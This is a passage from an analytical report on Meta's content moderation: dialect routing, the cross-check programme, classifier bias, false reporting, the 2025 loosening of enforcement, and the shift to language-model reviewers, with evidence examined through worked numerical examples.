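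Meta launched its dialect routing in November 2024. The system identifies a post's dialect and prioritizes sending it to the moderators most likely to understand it. Meta's final update in December 2025 counted 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four completed by September 2022 (Meta, 2025). One was still in progress, and Meta planned no further action on the other four. These included a proposal to track attacks on particular groups, so outsiders still can't tell from Meta's figures whether antisemitic or anti-Muslim posts are becoming more common.

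The update gives no measured results for dialect routing. Meta wrote only that it expected fewer errors, although the system had been running for a year.

Better routing may also take a long time to improve a classifier. Suppose reviewers who know a dialect wrongly label 5% of innocent posts, while other reviewers wrongly label 20%. If 70% of these posts go to the wrong reviewers, 15.5% of the labels are wrong. Perfect routing cuts the error rate to 5% for new labels. But if the platform has 100,000 old labels and adds 5,000 new ones a month, 11.6% of all labels will still be wrong after a year. Relabelling or discarding the old posts would help sooner, but Meta does not mention doing either in its updates.

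Civil society groups have disputed Meta's progress throughout. In a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), they welcomed BSR's findings as further evidence of problems that 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, had documented for years. In a joint letter to Meta in October 2024, published in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), twelve groups wrote that the company was still removing too much content about Palestine while inflammatory Hebrew posts were "running rampant", and asked for the Hebrew classifier's accuracy, precision and recall. The letter came just before Meta launched dialect routing, so it doesn't show whether the new system worked. 7amleh (2025) reported the following September that Meta was still failing to protect Palestinians from incitement in Hebrew.

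The groups disagree with Meta about more than routing. Human Rights Watch analysed cases of Meta restricting content about Palestine and identified four underlying causes, including the breadth of its rules on dangerous organisations. Like the account bans that journalists collected, these cases don't show how often Meta makes mistakes. Meta could largely settle the dispute about routing by having Palestinian Arabic speakers check random samples of decisions from before and after November 2024, and publishing the error rates.

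### Extra review for important users

Some users struggled to reach a suitable reviewer, while others were guaranteed several reviewers. Meta built a programme called cross-check to prevent over-enforcement, according to its *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021). Meta normally acts on a post as soon as software or a reviewer decides it breaks a rule, but under cross-check the post stays up while more people look at it.

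The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022, describes two routes into the programme. Meta kept lists of important users, including politicians, news organisations and business partners, whose posts always got further review. From 2021, it also used software to pick posts from any user that it might be about to remove by mistake. The same regional teams handled both, but had to deal with the listed users first:

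| | Users on Meta's lists | Posts picked by software |
|---|---|---|
| Further human review | Guaranteed | Only if reviewers have time |
| If nobody reviews the post | It stays up | Meta acts on it after two to four days |
| Share of reviewed posts found innocent | 30% to 90% | 70% to 80% |

The bottom row shows why extra review is valuable. Most of the posts that software picked and people then reviewed had broken no rule. The Board thought it highly likely that Meta was wrongly enforcing its rules against many of the posts that were not reviewed in time. Suppose software picks 1,000 posts and reviewers have time for 600. If half of the other 400 broke no rule, Meta wrongly penalises 200 posts that a reviewer could have cleared. The true share is uncertain because the software put the most likely mistakes first.

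Listed users also benefited when they did break the rules, because their posts stayed up during review. A post could go through up to five reviews before Meta acted, and any reviewer who found no violation could end the process. Decisions took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for users in the United States and about 17 for those in Afghanistan and Syria. The longest took 222 days. Meta told the Board that a post gets most of its views soon after it goes up, so a late removal prevents little of the harm. In one case, the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent. According to The Guardian, people viewed the video 56 million times before Meta removed it, and Meta blamed the delay on a backlog.

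Listed users were also more likely to benefit from exceptions to the rules. Specialists at Meta could consider a post's context or news value, but only about one in 10,000 posts identified for enforcement reached them through cross-check. The Board found that Meta chose users for the lists largely for business reasons. One consideration was how senior an executive would have to get involved if Meta made a mistake. The way onto the lists was less clear for journalists and civil society groups than for business partners.

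The Board made 32 recommendations. Meta agreed to clear the backlog, hide or remove some severe material during review, and separate users listed for business reasons from those listed for human rights reasons where possible. It refused to let users apply for the lists or to mark listed accounts publicly, arguing that this would help people manipulate the system. It renamed the list-based part of the programme in April 2024. According to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, the company asked the Board in March 2025 how to extend cross-check to more users. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* still described work on the recommendations as ongoing.

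Cross-check could affect training labels, but the Board did not investigate this. Listed users' posts got the most careful decisions, while posts that were not reviewed in time kept their original decision. If Meta trained its classifiers on both kinds of decision as if they were equally reliable, the labels would be most accurate for listed users.

Special treatment can also hide a classifier's faults without correcting them. One of Meta's lists was for users whose posts it had often wrongly removed. Meta also automatically exempted some accounts from particular rules, including reputable publishers that its spam classifier flagged because they posted so often. The exemption protected those publishers, but a small newspaper that posted as often would still be flagged. If Meta also used the known mistakes as training examples, both kinds of publisher would benefit.

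### Classifier errors by target group

Classifier scores help determine which posts reviewers see. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services that websites can use to score text for hate speech. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using four public data sets in which about half the posts were hateful.

The table shows results for two of the data sets, Civil Comments and ToxiGen. DriftGuard also used Civil Comments. ToxiGen consists mostly of machine-written statements that express prejudice without slurs or open abuse.

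| Service | Civil Comments: innocent posts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful posts missed | ToxiGen: innocent posts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
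| Perspective (Jigsaw) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The 33.2% figure for OpenAI is probably a misprint, because its reported accuracy of 70.3% on ToxiGen implies that it missed about 54% of the hateful posts. If so, four of the five services missed more than half of the veiled hate speech.

Some of these errors come from the threshold. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful posts in ToxiGen, but it scored a randomly chosen hateful post higher than a randomly chosen innocent one about 83% of the time. A website could therefore catch many more of these hateful posts by lowering the threshold, though it would also flag more innocent ones.

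Other errors depend on which group a post is about. Hartmann and colleagues compared results for eight groups and found that the services were generally most accurate for posts about women and much less accurate for posts about Jewish, disabled and LGBTQIA+ people. Google's service did especially badly on 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half of them hateful. It flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 innocent statements. The services also tended to over-moderate posts about Black people, and they missed hate speech most often when it was aimed at disabled people.

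To test whether the words for a group affected the scores, the researchers changed only those words and compared the results. Terms for minorities usually raised the score, and terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised it most. "Gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Terms for Latino people often lowered it slightly. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

Under the thresholds in TSPA's example, raising a post's score by 0.24, from 0.60 to 0.84, sends it to a human reviewer instead of leaving it up without review. If reviewers judge these posts correctly, the extra reviews produce more innocent examples containing the word "gay", which should make the next classifier less biased. The bias is likely to persist or grow only if reviewers defer to the score, or if the platform removes such posts without review and then treats the removals as confirmed violations.

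Hartmann and colleagues tested the services, not any platform's queues, so they could not see which of these happens in practice. They did find a likely source of the bias. In HateXplain, one of the data sets, 85% of the sentences that contained the neutral minority terms they tested were labelled as hate speech. A classifier trained on similar data could learn to treat those terms as signs of hate speech. The researchers suspect this happened to the commercial services, but they can't confirm it because the companies don't disclose enough about their training data.

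These error rates may also differ from those on a live platform. Websites can choose their own thresholds, and the services may have changed since 2024. Precision would be much lower where hate speech is rare. With Amazon's error rates on Civil Comments, it falls from about 92% when half the posts are hateful to about 11% when one in 100 is.

In work that began in 2019, Sap and colleagues linked errors in hate speech detection to African American English. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Sap's group found that features of this dialect correlated more strongly with hate speech than did features of English associated with white speakers. The problem persists in commercial services. Hartmann and colleagues examined a sample of wrongly flagged posts by hand and attributed between 1% and 7% of each service's errors to dialect.

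### Coordinated false reports

Users can influence routing directly by reporting posts, and a group that wants to silence someone can coordinate its reports. According to Makhijani and colleagues, two reports of the same post at different times can create two review jobs in Facebook's system, and a report about a whole page can create separate jobs for many of its posts.

Repeated reviews make an innocent post more likely to be removed if any one reviewer can remove it. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of wrongly removing the post, and 20 false reports lead to 20 independent reviews, the chance that at least one reviewer removes it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the platform combines the reports into a single review, the chance stays at 5%. Real reviews are not fully independent, since the same ambiguous phrase may mislead every reviewer or none, so the risk is probably smaller than in this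 example.

False reports can do harm even if reviewers reject all of them, because they use up time that reviewers could have spent on valid ones. A platform can limit this by ranking review jobs by severity and expected views instead of by the number of reports. But that may push valid reports about small communities to the bottom of the queue.

Public evidence on how often mass-reporting campaigns succeed is poor. TSPA describes scammers who mass-reported Instagram accounts, and Meta told the Oversight Board that one purpose of cross-check was to reduce removals based on false reports. Neither gives a success rate or shows that false reports changed a classifier. False reports could change one if reviewers wrongly upheld them or if the platform used unconfirmed reports as training labels. It is reasonable to suspect both, but no public case demonstrates either.

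Governments can also steer reviewers towards posts by reporting them, even if the reports are accurate. BSR recommended that Meta disclose how many reports it receives from governments, including Israel's, about posts that are legal but may break Meta's rules. In June 2025, Meta (2025) said that it doesn't remove content simply because a government asks, and that it first checks the post against its policies. Its December 2025 update listed BSR's recommendation as still in progress. Three months later, the appendix to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) marked a similar recommendation from the Oversight Board as complete, citing Meta's reports on requests from EU countries and Türkiye, neither of which covers requests from Israel.

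## What happened when Meta loosened enforcement in 2025?

On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would accept missing more violations in order to make fewer wrongful removals. *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (Hendrix, 2025) transcribes the video, in which he called this a trade-off and said "we're going to catch less bad stuff". The change is the largest public test of what happens when a platform raises its thresholds, but the results are hard to interpret because Meta rewrote some of its rules at the same time.

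### New rules and higher thresholds

Meta dropped several restrictions on posts about immigration and gender. Its new guidelines let users accuse people of "mental illness" or "abnormality" because of their gender or sexual orientation, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta policy fuels hate speech, survey finds*. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued that people should be able to post anything they could say on television or in Congress. EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that Meta was applying this standard selectively, particularly to allow more anti-LGBTQ+ speech.

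Meta also changed its enforcement. Its software had previously scanned for every kind of violation, but Meta now focused it on illegal and severe ones, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, Meta generally waited for somebody to report the post, though it continued to hide bullying from teenagers automatically.

Meta also raised the thresholds for automatic removal. In some cases it required several layers of review first, and it began using a language model as a second check on some posts. It audited its automated systems and switched off those that made too many mistakes while it worked on them. Suppose one of these systems removed 100,000 posts a month and half of them broke no rules. Switching it off would prevent 50,000 wrongful removals a month and leave up 50,000 violations, except for any that users reported.

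The best-known change, the end of fact-checking in the US, matters less here because, as Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* explains, Meta ranked posts lower rather than removing them when fact-checkers found falsehoods.

### Fewer mistakes and far fewer removals

Meta estimated that one to two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting actions against large spam attacks. By the end of March 2025, it had halved the number of mistakes in the US, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). In August, Meta said mistakes had fallen by more than 75% "on a weekly basis". It published its first worldwide precision figures in December. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that Meta still counted at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram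 in the third quarter of 2025, together more than 570,000 a day.

Meta also acted on much less content. The figures below come from EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) and The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. EMARKETER says its numbers cover Facebook and Instagram together, but for early 2025 they match Engadget's for Facebook alone.

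| Content Meta acted on | Early 2024 | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | Third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 7.4 million | 5.8 million | 3.4 million | 1.2 million |
| Bullying and harassment | 7.9 million | not given | 5.1 million | not given |
| Spam | 436 million | 730 million | 366 million | not given |

As the spam row shows, Facebook's spam removals also halved between late 2024 and early 2025. If Meta's count of mistakes included all spam, that drop alone could account for most of the reported 50% fall in mistakes. Spam removals were unusually high in late 2024, and the early 2025 figure was only 16% lower than a year earlier. Meta's estimate for December 2024 left out large spam attacks, and the later figures may too, but Engadget noted that Meta did not explain how it calculated the 50% fall.

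### Three ways to make fewer mistakes

Even at the same precision, wrongful removals rise and fall with the total, as Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) acknowledges. Suppose users post 1.2 million violations a month and a platform makes 1 million removals, 900,000 of them correct. Each of the changes below cuts its wrongful removals by three-quarters:

| | Violations posted | Removals | Wrongful removals | Precision | Recall |
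|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,200,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 90% | 75% |
| Removing less of everything | 1,200,000 | 250,000 | 25,000 | 90% | 19% |
| Dropping the rules behind three-quarters of violations | 300,000 | 250,000 | 25,000 | 90% | 75% |
| Better software | 1,200,000 | 925,000 | 25,000 | 97% | 75% |

Removing less of everything and dropping rules produce the same number of removals and mistakes, and the same precision. They differ only in recall, the share of violations the platform catches. A platform that drops rules still catches three-quarters of the posts that break its remaining rules, while one that removes less of everything catches one-fifth of violations.

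Meta's figures suggest that better software was not the main cause of the 75% drop in American mistakes. If better accuracy alone had caused it, precision would have risen from between 80% and 90% to at least 95%. Worldwide precision on Facebook was only a little over 90% in the third quarter of 2025. If American precision was similar, removals in the US must have fallen by between half and three-quarters. This is a rough estimate, because the December 2024 figure leaves out spam attacks and the worldwide one may not. But it supports the argument by SMEX, a digital rights group, and Social Media Today, a trade publication, that a company removing less content will naturally make fewer mistakes.

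Accuracy probably improved somewhat. Meta switched off its least reliable systems first, which raises average precision, and it used additional signals to improve others. On Instagram, the share of removals that were wrong fell from as much as 13% in the third quarter of 2025 to about 8% in mid-2026, while precision on Facebook barely changed.

For hate speech, correcting mistakes can explain only a small part of the change. Suppose 20% of the 5.8 million posts Facebook acted on in late 2024 were innocent, which is the top of Meta's range for all content. Then about 4.6 million were violations. By the third quarter of 2025, Facebook was acting on only 1.2 million posts, so it was catching at least 3.4 million (74%) fewer violations. Mistakes could explain the whole drop only if 79% of the earlier decisions were wrong.

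The rest of the fall must come from the narrower rules, from violations that Meta now leaves up, or from users posting less hate speech. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. In July 2026, the commissioner at an Australian Royal Commission on antisemitism asked Meta's policy director, Benjamin Good, for a plausible explanation of the 79% drop, and Good answered, "I truly don't know". He agreed that Meta may leave content up because nobody reports it, but said the company was monitoring this very carefully.

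Good also gave an example of the old system wrongly removing posts. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Jewish users told Good that Meta was removing their posts condemning antisemitism. A higher threshold could therefore help some of the same people who are now more likely to see abuse.

### More violent content on Facebook

Meta wrote in each report that the prevalence of rule-breaking content had stayed about the same in most categories. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was the main exception:

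| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth of 2024 | 0.06% to 0.07% | |
| First of 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and its own work to reduce mistakes |
| Second of 2025 | increased | Its own changes to reduce mistakes |
| Third of 2025 | 0.19% to 0.20% | Largely reviewer training and workflows, which affected labels |
| Fourth of 2025 | 0.15% to 0.16% | Adjustments to its detection technology |
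| Second of 2026 | 0.20% to 0.21% | Real-world events |

Each change looks small and has its own explanation, but together they roughly tripled the reported figure in 18 months. Some of that increase probably comes from the way reviewers label the sample. But Meta attributed the early part, the second-quarter rise, entirely to its effort to make fewer mistakes, and responded with further measures, including clearer guidance for enforcement. Meta's explanation is the clearest evidence that the trade-off Zuckerberg described was real.

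At the end of 2025, Meta adjusted its detection technology and cut prevalence by about a fifth within a quarter. This suggests that at least part of the problem was a setting Meta could reverse, not a self-reinforcing error. On Instagram, the same kind of content rose from 0.09–0.10% of views in late 2025 to 0.14–0.15% in mid-2026, and Meta again cited real-world events. That may well be right, but a higher threshold also lets through more of a sudden wave of such content.

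Much the same applies to bullying. Its prevalence on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. It rose again in the third quarter, when Meta mainly cited reviewer training. Bullying is one of the less severe violations for which Meta had begun to wait for reports from adults, so more people would see a spike before Meta acted on it. Social Media Today calculated that Meta's proactive rate for bullying had dropped by 20% by the third quarter. The drop is an almost automatic result of the new policy, but it means people had to see more of these posts before Meta removed them.

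Reported prevalence can also hide an increase when the rules change. UltraViolet (2025), an American women's rights group, argued in a letter that Meta's report probably understated the harm because Meta had narrowed its definition of harmful content. Suppose 200 views in every million are of posts that break a hate speech rule. The platform then narrows the rule so that it no longer covers 30% of such views, while views of everything the old rule covered grow by 40%, to 280. Only 196 of those count under the new rule, so the platform reports a slight improvement. It is not known whether anything like this happened at Meta. A spokesman said in June 2026 that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025", which could be true either because there was no real change or because the definition narrowed, as in this example.

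### A survey of users

UltraViolet and two LGBTQ organisations, GLAAD and All Out, surveyed users. Over 5,000 people responded according to the cover of their report, *More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025), but more than 7,000 according to the groups' other publications. GLAAD says respondents came from 86 countries and could answer in six languages. The Advocate reported that 72% saw more hate aimed at protected groups, 77% felt less safe, and more than a quarter had been the target of hate or harassment. One in six had experienced gender-based or sexual violence on Meta's platforms.

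We can't tell from these figures how much hate speech increased. The groups recruited people by email and social media as part of a campaign called Make Meta Safe, and people who had noticed more abuse were probably more likely to answer. Nobody had asked the same people the same questions in 2024, so respondents had to compare the two years from memory, after months of news about Meta's new rules. The survey deliberately focused on the groups that hate speech targets, which was reasonable because a platform-wide average could stay level while a minority saw much more abuse. But the survey couldn't establish that this happened without a baseline.

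### Threats against members of Congress

In *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, compared comments from the six months before and the six months after Meta's changes. Its researchers collected nearly eight million comments on posts by the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House of Representatives with the most Facebook followers. An AI system picked out comments likely to break Meta's *current* rules on violence, hateful conduct or bullying. Because the researchers applied the same rules to both periods, the narrowing of Meta's rules could not distort this comparison, whereas it can distort comparisons based on Meta's own prevalence figures.

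Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600. In its summary, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that hateful comments also rose about fourfold and that bullying doubled. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reported that these three kinds of abuse tripled overall.

The increase is too large to dismiss as noise, but it has several possible causes. People may have commented more. For that alone to explain the increase, about 81% of the eight million comments would have to date from the second period, more than four times as many as from the first. That seems like a lot, although the second period began with a new president taking office. Angrier politics could also have increased the share of threats on every platform. CCDH had no comparison group, such as comments on the same politicians' posts on a service that had not changed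 its moderation.

The threats may also have become more visible without becoming more common. The researchers could collect only comments that were still up. If people posted 9,000 threats in each period, and Meta removed 80% of them before the change and 16% afterwards, the researchers would have found 1,800 and then about 7,600, a rise caused entirely by under-enforcement. If they collected both sets at the same time, the older comments had more time to disappear, which would exaggerate the rise. An AI system can also mistake a joke or a quotation for a threat, though a constant rate of such mistakes would not produce a fourfold increase.

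CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, suggests that people did change, because a lack of enforcement makes violence "easier to justify". If so, there could be a feedback loop. Threats that Meta leaves up would encourage more threats, and if Meta trained its software to treat unreported comments as harmless, the software would become worse at recognising threats. The study doesn't test either step.

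Meta declined to address the findings because CCDH had not sent it the report before publication, according to eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026). Its spokesman's statement about hateful conduct does not contradict them, because it concerned a different rule from the one on threats. A few thousand comments about 100 politicians would also not noticeably change an average over all of Facebook. The findings call into question Meta's promise to keep using its software against illegal content, since the researchers believe that many of the comments could have been felonies.

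### Does reporting work?

Waiting for reports makes sense only if Meta acts on valid ones. In April 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that combats antisemitism, published the results of a test in which its researchers reported hateful and extremist content on Instagram. According to The Jerusalem Post, Instagram failed to remove 93% of it.

ADL chose the posts and judged them hateful, so some may have been allowed under Meta's looser rules. ADL also gives no comparable figure for 2024, and Meta's internal documents on scams show that it was already rejecting or ignoring many valid reports before the change. The test is therefore weak evidence that reporting got worse, but better evidence that user reports are a poor substitute for automatic detection, at least for the kind of content ADL reported. If Meta removes only 7% of such posts when they are reported and doesn't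 look for unreported ones, it removes at most 7% of all such posts.

Relying on user reports also means that Meta collects fewer labels for less severe violations, and that most of those labels are for posts users chose to report. Meta could fill the gap by training on the random samples it labels to measure prevalence, but it has not said whether it does so.

### What each avoided mistake cost

The hate speech figures roughly show the tradeoff between wrongful removals and misses. Suppose again that 20% of Facebook's 5.8 million decisions in late 2024 were wrong, and that 10% of the 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025 were. Meta then avoided about 1 million wrongful removals and gave up about 3.6 million correct ones, or 3.4 for each wrongful removal avoided. Under the cost rule, the change was worthwhile if a wrongful removal is at least 3.4 times as bad as a miss. If half of the earlier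 decisions were wrong, Meta gave up only about 0.7 correct removals for each wrongful one it avoided, and the change looks far better.

Both results depend on invented error rates for hate speech, because Meta's published averages cover all violations together. Both also count the whole drop in removals as misses, even if some of it came from rules that now allow more posts or from people posting less hate speech. Meta publishes prevalence, content actioned, proactive rate, appeals and restored content for hateful conduct, but not recall. Its European report includes recall figures, but only for the second half of 2025, so they can't be compared with the period before the change.

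Meta could still work out much of the answer. It could take random samples of posts from late 2024 and from 2026, including posts it removed, and have the same reviewers label each post under both the old and new rules. Comparing the two sets of labels would show how much Meta now permits that it used to ban as hate speech. Checking which violations it had removed would give its recall (the share of violations it removed) for each period and show how many more it now misses.

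## Does handing review to language models break the loop?

While Meta was loosening its rules, it was preparing to replace many of its reviewers with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models need fewer labels from past decisions, which could weaken some feedback loops. But if similar models are used to remove posts, decide appeals and measure the results, their mistakes may go unnoticed.

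### Reading the rule

A conventional classifier learns from labelled posts, not from the text of the platform's rules. After a rule change, it keeps applying the old rule until reviewers have labelled enough new examples. A language model can take the text of the rule as input along with the post, so if the platform edits the text, the next decision can follow the new version.

*Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington and colleagues, 2025) tests such a system for hate speech. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It splits a hate speech policy into passages, finds the ones most relevant to a post and gives them to a language model, which returns a decision on whether the post breaks the policy and an explanation. The researchers did not train the system on labelled posts. They work for Contextual AI, which offers it to customers.

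In the first experiment, the system classified 3,728 short sentences from HateCheck, a public test set. It scored 0.988 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.996 when the researchers counted only its hate categories, so reading the policy did not make the system more accurate than the best existing service.

For the second experiment, the researchers added Trump voters, furries (people who identify with cartoon-like animal characters) and homeless people to the policy's list of protected groups. The system scored 0.972 on sentences about them. Neither Perspective nor OpenAI's service was given these additions. Perspective's hate category scored only 0.143, but OpenAI's service scored 0.968 with all its categories switched on. A model that flags abuse of anyone can therefore pass this test without using the policy.

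The third experiment is more convincing because it required the system to permit abuse that it would normally flag. The researchers removed one group at a time from the policy, and the system correctly allowed 97% to 99% of the sentences about that group. But some of these edits also changed decisions about Trump voters, who were still protected:

| Policy | Hateful sentences about Trump voters caught | Innocent sentences about Trump voters allowed |
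|---|---|---|
| All three groups protected | 94.1% | 84.9% |
| Furries removed | 86.4% | 75.5% |
| Homeless people removed | 85.0% | 84.9% |

After furries were removed from the policy, the system wrongly flagged more posts about Trump voters and also missed more that broke the rules. Willats and colleagues suspect this happened because definitions in the policy overlap. A platform can change a rule in minutes by editing the policy, but it would need to retest the other rules too.

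A model that reads the policy and never retrains on its own decisions doesn't meet the second part of the loop test, so its errors can't grow through retraining, but they can last as long as the platform uses the model. However, Meta does train its models on earlier decisions by human reviewers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

### Meta's rollout in 2026

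In May 2025, Meta reported that language models were outperforming people in "select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirmed that the new tools use large language models, and named Accenture among the companies that had supplied reviewers.

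By June, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times report. Meta planned to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) also gave the 50% figure, but the planned 90% seems to be a share of tasks, not of staff as the title says. The Financial Times's sources expected savings of billions of dollars, which would help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied that savings were the reason for the change and said the models did better work.

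Meta has published several results in support of that:

| Area | Result reported by Meta |
|---|---|
| Adult sexual solicitation | Twice as much caught as by review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes |
| Scams that steal login details | 5,000 attempts a day stopped that no review team had caught |
| Impersonation of celebrities | Over 80% fewer user reports about the most impersonated |
| Ads with scams and other serious violations | 7% fewer views |
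| Average in later tests | 13% fewer mistakes than people, and 10% more violations found |

### What the comparisons leave out

Meta's announcements don't include the number of posts in each test, the share that broke the rules, or the results by language. It is also unclear whether the models and the reviewers judged the same posts. If they did, and the models caught twice as much sexual solicitation, the reviewers must have missed at least half of it. That is possible, but software can also scan posts that never reach a reviewer, so some of the doubling may come from checking more posts rather than judging them better.

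The choice of reviewers matters too. Before deployment, Meta compares each model with its "most experienced reviewers", which is a demanding test. But the 13% figure is relative to "humans", who might be experts or hurried contractors.

A lower average error rate can also hide a group for whom moderation got worse. Suppose 90% of decisions are about posts in widely spoken languages and 10% are about posts in smaller ones. If human reviewers get 10% wrong in both groups, and a model gets 8% wrong in the first and 15% wrong in the second, the model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall (8.7% instead of 10%) but 50% more on posts in smaller languages.

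Some of Meta's staff describe roughly this problem. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises a Guardian report from November in which employees said the models struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and took down posts they shouldn't have. Employees also said that mistakes had become harder to fix. Sources told the Financial Times that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, a claim Meta rejects. Anonymous complaints can't establish an error rate, but Meta could answer them by publishing error rates for each language.

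Because language models are cheap, a platform may also use them to make more decisions. If it made 15% more decisions, the total number of mistakes would stay about the same even if mistakes per decision fell by 13%.

Facebook's published precision has barely changed since late 2025, but this is not evidence for or against the claim. If one removal in ten was wrong, 13% fewer mistakes would raise precision only from 90% to 91.3%. That increase is too small to distinguish from rounding or from the effects of other changes Meta made over that time.

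### Safety-Flag

Independent tests show that language models differ widely in how much they flag. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had models judge about 1,400 items from seven public data sets, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the innocent items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, whereas OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the innocent items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. A platform that switched from Llama to OLMo under the same rules would go from removing far too much to removing far too little.

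Which model is best depends on how common harmful posts are and how bad it is to miss one. Hu calculates the average cost per post as

cost = (1 − b) × f + b × w × m

Here b is the share of posts that are harmful, f is the share of innocent posts flagged, m is the share of harmful posts missed, and a miss is w times as bad as a false alarm. The table applies this formula to Hu's error rates for 1,000 posts. The last row shows a system that flags nothing, for comparison.

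| Model | 5% harmful, equal costs | 5% harmful, misses 10 times as bad | 50% harmful, equal costs | 50% harmful, misses 10 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 120 | 364 | 320 | 2,754 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 181 | 220 | 137 | 528 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 262 | 296 | 174 | 511 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 67 | 179 | 153 | 1,274 |
| Flag nothing | 50 | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |

Hu compares the open models and recommends OLMo when harmful content is rare, Qwen in most other cases, and Gemma when harmful content is common and missing it would do great harm. The recommendation for OLMo is weak because GPT-4.1 mini, which Hu tested only for reference, misses fewer harmful posts and wrongly flags fewer harmless ones. Also, wherever OLMo's errors would do less total harm than Qwen's, flagging nothing would do even less.

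These results don't mean that platforms should switch their models off. Several of the data sets contain innocent items chosen to look harmful, so false alarms would probably be much rarer on ordinary posts. A platform that can see a model's probabilities can also adjust the threshold for flagging a post instead of changing the model.

Hu also tested whether people can use a model's confidence to choose which cases to check. Gemma gets 173 of every 1,000 items wrong. If people check the 500 it is least confident about, 42 mistakes remain among the other 500. The same review reduces OLMo's mistakes from about 322 to about 124. Human review therefore helps much more when a model's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes.

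Few platforms could have people check half of all decisions, though. If people checked only the 1% of decisions in which Gemma was least confident, they could correct at most 10 of its 173 mistakes.

All six general-purpose models in the main comparison were overconfident. Adjusting each model's probabilities with a single number cut the gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. This makes a rule such as "remove above 95%" more meaningful, but it doesn't change which posts the model is least sure about.

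Overconfidence is especially risky when a platform uses a model to decide which posts human reviewers never see. According to TechRound, Meta's report for early 2025 described language models taking posts out of review queues when they were highly confident that the posts were harmless. This saves reviewers' time, but if Meta later used those posts as harmless examples in training, the next model could learn the first one's mistakes.

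Hu tested four models built for moderation. On average, they raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma missed so many partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm.

Most of the models in Safety-Flag are small and much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, and all the items are in English, so the exact error rates are a poor guide to Meta's systems. The results are more useful as evidence that a single accuracy figure, or a claim of "13% fewer mistakes", doesn't show which way a model errs.

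### Where models could weaken a loop

Language models could fill many of the gaps in platforms' labels. The Pinterest system described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* labels over a million items a day, about 100 times as many as people could, at less than a tenth of the cost. A platform could use such a model to label some of the low-scoring posts that reviewers don't have time to read, so that it depends less on labels for posts its classifier scores highly.

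Cheap labels could also keep a language from being neglected just because it started with few review slots. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can add capacity in any language when needed. That extra capacity could have made a difference in May 2021, when Meta was short of Arabic and Hebrew reviewers. But a model can cover a language without classifying posts in it accurately, and if it misinterprets a dialect, it can now repeat that error on every post.

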